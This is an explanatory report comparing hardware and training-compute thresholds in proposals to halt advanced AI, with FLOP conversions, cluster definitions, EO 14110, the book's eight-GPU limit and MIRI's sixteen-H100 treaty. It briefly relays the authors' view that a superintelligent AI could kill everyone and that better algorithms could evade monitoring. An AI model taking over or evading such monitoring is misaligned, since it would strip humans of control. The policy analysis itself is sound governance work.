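# Chip-count and cluster-size thresholds in proposals to halt AI or limit it to tools

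## How AI chips and clusters are measured

Several recent plans to stop the development of the most advanced AI, or to allow it only in forms that people can control, would limit how many AI chips anyone may assemble or how much computation may go into one AI model. Such limits appear in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit; *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI; and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre. Some of these plans count chips and others count arithmetic operations, so comparing them requires converting between the units. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The H100, made by the American company NVIDIA, is the usual reference for comparing chips.

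The plans aim either to halt all work on more capable AI or to limit development to "tool AI". *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, so preventing superintelligence means stopping all AI research and development. Under a halt, existing systems such as ChatGPT could perhaps keep running on monitored chips. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines tool AI as AI that lacks a high level of at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was highly capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. Aguirre admits that the boundary is not firm, since a very general and very capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A chip count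 cannot determine whether a system is tool AI, though many narrow tools need little hardware. By his figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Why regulate hardware at all

A trained model is a file. Anyone who has it can copy it for almost nothing, send it across a border, and run it on far fewer machines than it took to train. Data and algorithms are just as hard to control once published. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are more like ordinary property. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, the owner can shut others out, if only by cutting the power, and an inspector can count the units in a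 rack.

AI chips are expensive, and very few firms can make them. The shutdown page on the If Anyone Builds It site puts the price of an H100 at around $30,000, so a thousand would cost about $30 million, not including the building or electricity. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. NVIDIA then had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which include the H100). The shutdown page estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate this supply chain.

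The argument for hardware limits is stronger for training AI than for running it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, and they acknowledge that some specialised systems could pose major risks on small amounts of hardware. A hardware limit therefore has to act mainly before a dangerous model exists, because counting chips is much less effective once the model file has leaked.

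### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware computes. They differ in the same way as kilometres driven and kilometres per hour, but their similar spellings are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's H100 specifications use "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), also from NVIDIA, uses "FLOPs" for a count of operations.

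To get from speed to total, multiply by time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the simplest case: one A100, the chip NVIDIA sold before the H100, runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s, and in a week it gets through 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That figure assumes the chip never waits for anything. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and the share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. The full conversion is:

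**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Take 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and run them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

1,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 10^18 FLOP/s, or a billion billion operations per second. It would take about 290 days to reach a total of 10^25 FLOP, while 10,000 H100s would take 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that runs longer than around nine months, slightly less than 290 days, don't make economic sense. A thousand chips is a small cluster by industry standards. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4 23 times a month.

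The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as the range considered healthy, but they found an average of about 20% in a group of NVIDIA's clusters and 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% when it estimates what the developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on training. At 20%, the thousand chips above would produce half as much, about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

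Developers can also get their own figure badly wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the reported utilisation was 54%, but counters built into the chips measured 26%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to the training software, which had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design and inflated the total roughly threefold. A regulator who relied on self-reported totals would have to worry about errors or lies that understate the size of a run.

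This matters for where a plan puts its limit, because three different things can carry one:

- **The speed of the hardware.** A limit in chips or in peak FLOP/s applies to a cluster whether it is training a model, answering customers or standing idle. Utilisation drops out of the sum. An inspector needs a list of the chips and an agreed rating for each.
- **The total computation in a training run.** A training cap, in FLOP, depends on how long the chips ran and how hard they worked, and nobody can read either off the racks.
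- **The speed of a running model.** This limit concerns the operations per second that go into one system's output after training. If 1,000 H100s serve a hundred separate copies of a model, ten chips to each, the hardware has a peak of about 10^18 FLOP/s and each copy runs on only about 10^16.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists total FLOP and FLOP/s separately for this reason. It also separates the level at which a proposal requires a licence or monitoring from the higher level at which it prohibits the activity. Only four of the eight proposals include any threshold.

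Proposals differ on what to count toward total FLOP. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That reason is weaker now that developers use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning after pre-training. Aguirre would count nearly all the computation that contributed to the model, including what another AI used to generate its training data. The same model can therefore have quite different official totals under the two methods.

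Heim and Koessler also have a more basic concern, which is that training compute is only loosely related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error score, a lower error score tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should generally not use it to decide what happens to those models afterwards. A plan that prohibits everything above a fixed number does use the threshold to make that decision.

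### Why one chip has several speeds

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses to store each number it works on. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but it also means less data to move and simpler arithmetic, so the chip performs more operations per second. The rated speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves.

The H100's 16-bit rating follows from its design. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can complete 4,096 operations per clock cycle, and it runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these numbers gives 989 trillion FLOP/s. The table lists this figure with the chip's other ratings and those of the GB200, from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation, which introduced 4-bit arithmetic. The GB200's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are based on the theoretical speed-ups that Pedersen and colleagues give.

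| Precision | H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | H100 with "sparsity" | GB200 (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 3,958 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit | none | none | 10,000 |

NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* (2026), a guide for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means the figure assumes sparsity, and that the value is half without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications when enough of a model's numbers are zero, in the right pattern. Using the figure from the sparsity column for an ordinary training run therefore overstates each chip's speed by a factor of two. H100s also differ in speed, and the version that plugs into a standard server slot is about a quarter slower than the one in the table. MIRI's draft treaty avoids both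 problems by defining an "H100-equivalent" as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Low-precision ratings also somewhat overstate a chip's performance. In tests on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic made large matrix multiplications about 3.4 times faster, against a theoretical factor of four. The gain in a real training run can be much smaller. In a run they followed on 6,144 GB200s, which mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic, the number of operations per second hardly changed when engineers switched to 16-bit alone for debugging, presumably because of other bottlenecks. Under a threshold set in rated FLOP/s, a chip will still count as four times as fast at 4-bit as at 16-bit.

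### What makes a pile of chips a cluster

A cluster is a set of AI chips housed or networked together so that they can work on one task. During training, each chip processes its share of the data or of the model, then exchanges results with the others so that they all start the next step from the same version of the model. The speed of the network matters because a large run repeats this cycle many times, and chips sit idle when the exchange is slow.

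Pedersen and colleagues came across a robotics model that was training on 256 H100s with disappointing utilisation because somebody had left a debugging option on. The option made the machines send extra checking messages over a slow channel every time they exchanged results. Turning it off raised utilisation by a factor of two and a half, with no change to the chips or their rated speed.

Inside a server, NVIDIA's own links carry 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100, about seven times as much as the standard connection. Chips in different servers communicate over the data centre's network. A rule that counts only chips with fast links between them therefore covers the clusters best suited to large training runs, but not the same number of chips scattered across offices. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as one way to enforce a cap. But they use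 "cluster" for any computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart, and they warn that large AI projects would become harder to detect if training across many data centres became practical. A definition that requires all the chips to be in one building would not cover such training.

### The threshold in Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had its own cluster threshold. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require anyone to get permission to build one.

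Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the rule covered a cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer (whole-number) or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Two machines counted as transitively connected if a chain of such links ran between them. A separate clause required reports on any model that took more than 10^26 operations in total to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Under the conversion formula, a cluster at the hardware threshold running at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

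In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion. Two data centres in different cities with 60,000 H100s each would not have been subject to the duty, however fast the connection between them. The interim wording also didn't specify a precision, so fewer chips could reach the threshold at lower precision. It takes about 51,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 10,000 GB200s in 4-bit.

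## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: eight GPUs

The lowest hardware threshold in the debate comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. They want a treaty requiring all computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs to be kept where observers from several signatory countries can monitor it. They suggest allowing up to, "say", eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 outside these sites. Having nine "in your garage, unmonitored by the international authority" would be illegal.

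The book's online supplement repeats the figure on a page that answers the complaint *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. The answer begins with "Yes" and again puts "(say)" before the number, so eight seems to be an example of a low limit rather than an exact figure the authors insist on. The supplement's page on shutting down AI development describes its measures as first-draft ideas that nobody should treat as authoritative. MIRI's later draft treaty raises the number to sixteen.

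### What would be illegal

The offence is having more than eight such chips without monitoring. A cloud company with 50,000 H100s could keep serving customers from a facility that inspectors can enter, as long as nobody there trained or ran a more powerful new AI. Eight is therefore a lower threshold, the size at which a plan begins to require reporting, a licence or monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban AI research, and the ban would presumably apply even to someone with one chip or none.

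The supplement and the line about the garage both refer to individuals, but the treaty would cover all the relevant computing power, whoever has it. A university department with sixteen H100s would be over the limit. The proposal refers to computing power being "consolidated", which suggests that the department would have to move its chips to a monitored site. Consolidation in this sense doesn't settle who owns the chips, so the department could perhaps still own them and use them remotely.

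Reviewers who disliked the book mostly described its eight-GPU limit correctly. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in Asterisk, describes a rule against owning more than eight of 2024's most powerful GPUs without international monitoring. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes a ban on possessing more than eight "state-of-the-art" GPUs without oversight, but omits the date. Without the date, the limit would allow more computing power each time NVIDIA released a faster chip, whereas a limit fixed at the level of eight 2024 chips is reached with fewer chips as they get faster. If the limit is measured in H100s, as it is in the supplement, four GB200s already exceed it.

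The H100 wasn't the most advanced GPU of 2024, however, because NVIDIA announced its Blackwell generation that March. Based on the GB200's 16-bit rating, eight Blackwell chips have about as much computing power as twenty H100s. The thresholds in the book and the supplement could therefore differ by a factor of two and a half.

Both versions limit hardware, not the total computation in a training run or the speed of a running model. They do restrict how much training someone could do in secret in a given time. Eight H100s have a combined peak of about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation they would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, which was Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for biological models. The same eight chips would need about a thousand years to reach the order's general threshold.

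### Why the number is so low

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous, so any limit will probably be too low or too high. They write that "Erring too high means everyone dies," whereas a limit that is too low stops a few people from pursuing interesting projects. They admit that something would be lost, and that proposing the rule brings them no joy, but they don't think the loss is big enough to justify finding out exactly where the danger begins.

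*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports its claim that few people would notice the limit by citing the price of nine H100s, which would be at least $270,000. Max Harms of MIRI makes the same point in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He says that eight top GPUs cost over $200,000, though eight may sound like a small number, and that most people don't keep dozens of them at home.

The price means the rule would leave most people alone, but the limit is also far below what the most powerful models need. The supplement's shutdown page says that training a cutting-edge AI in 2025 takes more than 100,000 chips, which is more than 12,500 times the proposed limit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI won't always need that much hardware. Even if governments banned new language models and large data centres, people could learn something about how intelligence works by studying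 existing models, then use it to invent algorithms efficient enough to evade the monitoring. Cutting the requirement from 100,000 chips to eight would take between thirteen and fourteen halvings, a wide margin that will last only if the research ban holds.

Collier thinks the chip proposal depends on much more specific beliefs than the book acknowledges. One is that a superintelligent AI could improve its own code so well that how much hardware it had would hardly matter. Harms replies that he has never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously suggest this. If this belief were true, a chip limit would do little against a superintelligence that already existed, though it might still help to prevent one. The case for a low limit requires an intermediate view, in which hardware matters enough for a limit to work but the amount needed could fall a very long way.

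### Whether the argument leads to eight

The argument supports a low number, but it doesn't pick out eight. Suppose governments are choosing between a limit of a hundred chips and a limit of eight. On the authors' reasoning, the lower limit is better if:

**reduction in the probability of extinction × loss from extinction > value of the projects it prevents**

If extinction is counted as the loss of eight billion lives at $10 million each, the loss is $8 × 10^16, and lowering its probability by one in a million is worth $80 billion. That could easily exceed the value of every project that needs between nine and a hundred unmonitored chips. But the same calculation can be repeated to compare a limit of four chips with eight, and one with four. Each lower limit affects more people and so costs more, but with a loss this large, even a minute reduction in risk can justify it.

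Justifying a limit of eight GPUs would require estimates of how quickly the risk falls as the limit falls, and of how many projects each reduction would prevent. The supplement gives neither. Without them, the argument supports a limit of sixteen or two equally well, and there is no obvious reason to stop before zero.

There are two practical reasons for a limit of around eight chips, though neither appears in the supplement's argument for the figure. NVIDIA's standard H100 server holds eight chips, so the rule would amount to one server per owner, which is easy to explain and check. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that running a single copy of a trained model may take a few dozen chips, which could justify a limit below that level.

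A more serious problem is the assumption that the only harm from setting the limit too low is the loss of some projects. A lower limit covers more owners and needs more inspectors, and it may give more governments a reason to refuse the treaty. If a limit of eight made the treaty much less likely than a limit of a thousand would, choosing eight could increase the danger. Nine chips in a garage are also far harder to find than a large data centre. Setting the limit too low therefore also carries some risk of catastrophe, and the asymmetry is smaller than the supplement suggests.

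Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think the policy is impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy" if implemented. Harms asks how it would do that, since people could keep using ChatGPT, and he favours exceptions for medical AI under proper oversight. He accepts that NVIDIA's share price would fall and that, if the next generation of AI turned out to be safe, giving it up would leave people poorer than they might have been. Those losses come almost entirely from halting new AI. Raising the unmonitored limit from eight chips to a thousand while keeping the halt would recover very little of the money, so the economic objection is a weak argument against setting the limit at eight.

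### The exchange over MacAskill's review

The number became part of a public argument in September 2025, after the philosopher William MacAskill posted a critical review of the book on X. He quoted the book's call to make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they had been doing, a passage that does not mention eight GPUs. MacAskill thought this was extremely unlikely to happen and that it distracted from more concrete measures. He also thought it could do harm if governments implemented it badly, since stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up.

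In *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI interpreted a paragraph by MacAskill as rejecting government monitoring of computing power. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Bensinger was reading too much into it and suggested that MacAskill had probably meant to object to crude tools "like banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". A MIRI researcher called this description of the book a straw man. In the book, having more than eight of the most advanced 2024 GPUs was a possible threshold for international monitoring, which would check that nobody used the chips to bring superintelligence closer.

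MacAskill later conceded in the comments on Bensinger's post that he had worded the sentence poorly, "in ways Habryka clarified". He said he definitely didn't think compute monitoring was a bad idea, because it seemed good for society to have more options. The phrase about banning more than eight GPUs was Habryka's, not MacAskill's.

The MIRI researcher was right about what the book proposes, since monitored owners can have as many chips as they like. But a private person who wants nine H100s at home and can't get an international authority to monitor the house faces something very close to a ban. The supplement more or less accepts this when it answers "Yes" to the charge of controlling how many chips individuals can own.

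MacAskill still disagreed with the book's strategy. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and preferred to pursue many smaller measures at once, including ways to slow AI down at the critical stage. He also worried that people persuaded by the book might accept an intense centralisation of AI development, which could make it easier for a group of humans to seize power. This worry is fair for consolidation at any threshold, because whoever controls the monitored sites controls most of the world's AI hardware. Observers from several countries would help, provided the host government lets them do their job.

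Bensinger's best argument in the exchange applies even to people who expect AI to be safe. He wrote that they should still want governments to be able to slow it down later if the evidence changes, and that this requires monitoring to begin early. This is a good reason to monitor large clusters, but a much weaker one for a threshold as low as eight, since nine unmonitored chips would hardly affect a government's ability to slow the leading companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He didn't endorse the book's full demand, but he thought that authors who believed it necessary should say so, however unlikely it was to succeed.

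### Data-centre chips and graphics cards

In the same comment thread, the MIRI researcher pointed out that "more than 8 GPUs" makes people think of gaming hardware, and quoted the supplement's claim that AI chips are typically "tens to thousands of times" faster at AI work than consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Another commenter objected that this was the wrong comparison, because a limit on GPUs would affect consumer graphics cards long before it affected CPUs, and an H100 is not thousands of times better than a good graphics card.

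A contributor to that part of the supplement conceded most of the point, saying that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs was certainly not a thousandfold and probably not even tenfold. NVIDIA also sells desktop GPUs for AI work that often come within a factor of three of its data-centre chips, and the contributor expected a treaty to class these as AI chips and control them. The contributor defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how burdensome the treaty would be. On this view, banning the best consumer GPUs would be tolerable, but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The draft was meant to leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a technical body.

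A third participant thought the main difference between the H100 and the RTX 5080, a gaming card, was memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and the RTX 5080 has 16, while both run at about 50 trillion FLOP/s. The commenter then admitted overlooking the H100's faster low-precision arithmetic and quicker memory access. The H100's 16-bit rating is about twenty times higher than 50 trillion FLOP/s, so that figure leaves out most of the speed that matters for AI. Memory is still a constraint, since it would take forty RTX 5080s to hold as much data as eight H100s.

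The limit's effect on owners of graphics cards depends on how chips are counted. If the limit is based on computing speed, someone could own up to twenty-four desktop cards that are each a third as fast as an H100, or eighty that are a tenth as fast. Hardly any gamer would come close, though a small company or a university lab might. If the rule counts AI chips regardless of speed, nine of those desktop cards would break it, and they would probably cost much less than $270,000.

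## MIRI's draft treaty: sixteen H100-equivalents

MIRI's draft treaty counts AI chips by their computing speed, so a slow chip counts for less than a fast one. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that international inspectors monitor. Sixteen is twice the book's figure. According to a footnote to *Article II*, the treaty's list of definitions, eight was a clearly safe limit and sixteen is "likely still safe for some time yet". Unlike the book, the draft also limits the total computation in a training run.

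### The treaty and the agreement

The draft has two main versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a warning that its authors are not policymakers and don't know international law well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reworked it that November for MIRI's Technical Governance Team as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call it an agreement, not a treaty.

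Both texts set the hardware limit at sixteen H100-equivalents and have the same three training thresholds. MIRI presents all these numbers as best guesses that need more study. The treaty rates the H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s, and a later revision of the agreement rates it at 989 trillion. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a conference version, which omits the appendices but keeps the limit of sixteen and the main training thresholds.

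The treaty and the agreement differ much more in their institutions. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. It would decide most questions by majority vote. Under the agreement, the Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. Each could veto decisions by a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections. Both would rely heavily on their own intelligence services to check on everyone else.

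This makes the same threshold a much heavier burden under the agreement than under the treaty. Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about two weeks. Under the treaty, Brazil reports the run, and the company can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. Under the agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site must both approve the run in writing.

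### What counts as a covered chip cluster

MIRI's term for a cluster above the hardware limit is a "covered chip cluster". The limit is:

**16 × 990 trillion FLOP/s = 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s**

Chips count towards the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
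- somebody has networked them to work together, whatever the speed of the connection.

*Article II* also gives the limit in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a unit from American export controls that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840. In 8-bit arithmetic it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. TPP also excludes the speedup from sparsity, so a cluster's size doesn't depend on which line of the specification sheet an inspector reads. Executive Order 14110 left that problem open. The definition uses the figure 15,840 twice, once for the TPP of one H100 and once for the speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. The figures match because both calculations multiply 990 by 16.

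The table applies the limit to hardware in a single building. The GB200 figures use its 16-bit rating of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Covered chip cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | No |
| Two eight-chip H100 servers and one more H100 | 17 | Yes |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | Yes |
| Six GB200 chips | 15.2 | No |
| Seven GB200 chips | 17.7 | Yes |
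| One GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 182 | Yes |

Two H100 servers escape only because a covered cluster must have *more* than sixteen H100-equivalents. The paragraph on chips that can stay unmonitored describes them as having a capacity of "less than 16", so a cluster of exactly sixteen fits neither description. The definition presumably takes priority, in which case the university department with sixteen H100s that would break the book's limit could keep them where they are.

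Small owners have less room under the limit with NVIDIA's newer hardware, since a single NVL72 rack has more than eleven times the permitted computing power. *Article II* lists the rack as an example of a covered cluster, along with three H100 servers in one building, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

Suppose a company has nine H100s in each of two offices in different cities. If the offices have an ordinary internet connection and run separate jobs, they are counted separately and neither is over the limit. If the connection is faster than 25 gigabits per second, they count as one covered cluster of eighteen H100-equivalents. They also count as one cluster, at any connection speed, if the company uses all the chips to train one model. Executive Order 14110 would not have counted the two offices together in either case.

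Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people are unlikely to create a cluster by accident. It is still slow for AI hardware, as NVIDIA's links inside an H100 server are almost 300 times faster.

The definition does not depend on who owns the chips, so two firms on different floors of an office block, each with nine H100s, would apparently form a covered cluster even if neither knew about the other. Governments would need rules for who must declare such a cluster and how close together chips must be to count as being in the same place.

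The definition of an AI chip may also include hardware designed for other purposes that people can effectively repurpose for AI, such as graphics cards. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they rely on the cluster's total computing power. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that measure, between 48 and 160 PCs would match sixteen H100s. Hobbyists don't usually have that many, but a gaming café or an animation studio might. The final definition would have to exclude such businesses if MIRI doesn't want inspectors there.

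MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announces that the agreement's definition now also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, because a definition based on computing power alone left a gap.

### The training thresholds

The limit of sixteen applies to the speed of hardware. Three separate thresholds apply to the total computation in a training run:

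- Above 10^22 FLOP, a run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal.

Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The technical body can also make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Post-training normally means further training after a model's main run, but here it also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall the released models, but Scher and colleagues think they can still prevent large modifications to them, so post-training has a lower cap.

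Under both texts, a developer must count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. An H100 therefore uses up the training allowance twice as fast in 8-bit mode as in 16-bit mode, though it still counts as one H100-equivalent under the hardware limit.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but developers find out what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. The draft treaty limits computation instead, because governments can do that in advance.

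Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. AI companies use "scaling laws" to predict how a model's error score will fall as they add computation. MIRI argues that these formulas can't provide the answer, because someone would still have to work out what a given error score means for real-world abilities, and because the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same, when both have been improving quickly.

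MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as a gamble. The first bet is that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that secret research after that date won't lower the requirement to 10^22 FLOP, below which training runs aren't monitored. Inspectors would help address secret research by allowing monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the training code would be a sign that somebody had broken the research ban.

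The 10^24 FLOP cap would have prohibited the training of some existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap costs around a million dollars. A commenter on its post pointed out that the EU's AI Act begins to treat general-purpose models as a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. The commenter suspected that regulators had chosen their thresholds more for political feasibility than for safety, and MIRI partly agreed in its reply.

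MIRI proposed a cap below the level of the models of the time, though it didn't think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense. It did so partly because it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, and it cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, 10^24 FLOP would produce as capable a model after two years as 9 × 10^24 FLOP did at the start. MIRI also thought that leading models might be close to some dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research without human help. If so, a cap at the existing frontier would leave little margin.

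Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to defend an eight-GPU threshold, but MIRI is more open here that an overly strict cap would sacrifice a great deal of what AI could offer. It wants people to have AI as advanced as possible without much extra risk of catastrophe.

Another commenter suggested that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for a superintelligence. No chip limit could prevent such a run, and the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on preventing it. This seems right. The thresholds are useful only if a superintelligence requires far more compute than a few chips can provide, and the ban on research into better algorithms exists largely to keep that requirement high.

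### How the training thresholds lead to sixteen chips

According to MIRI, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which each H100 has a peak of 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 50%:

**16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.50 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s**

**10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days**

**10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.1 million seconds, or 731 days**

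On an unmonitored cluster of the maximum size, then, someone could fairly easily pass the point at which a run needs approval, but would have to wait two years to pass the training cap. MIRI considers this "somewhat impractical". Scher and colleagues repeat the calculation for other cluster sizes, and the same assumptions also give the time to reach the post-training cap:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
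|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The assumptions are optimistic about what a developer could achieve, which makes sense for a safety limit. At 20% utilisation, the average NVIDIA's engineers found in a group of the company's clusters, sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

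MIRI's two-year figure applies to H100s, not to every set of chips with the same official size, and it is less cautious for newer chips. Six GB200s are just under the hardware limit, but they can use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can't. At 50% utilisation of their full 4-bit rating, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 386 days, roughly half MIRI's figure. A real run would probably take longer, because low precision speeds up training by less than the ratings suggest.

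The post-training cap is a bigger problem. MIRI's explanation for the number sixteen gives the times needed to reach 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but omits the time for 10^23, the post-training cap. Someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could download an existing model and exceed that cap in about 73 days. The largest open models would be hard to train in the memory of sixteen chips, so the problem mainly concerns smaller ones. The hardware limit would have to be 1.6 H100s for a prohibited post-training run to take two years, as a prohibited full training run would on sixteen. A limit that low would affect far more people and be far harder to enforce, so MIRI's cap on post-training has to rely much more on deterrence and informants than its cap on full training runs does.

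### Hobbyists, cost and enforcement

MIRI also chose sixteen for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. People with a few old games consoles wouldn't exceed the limit by accident. The training threshold of 10^22 FLOP is also high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it while training small, legal models.

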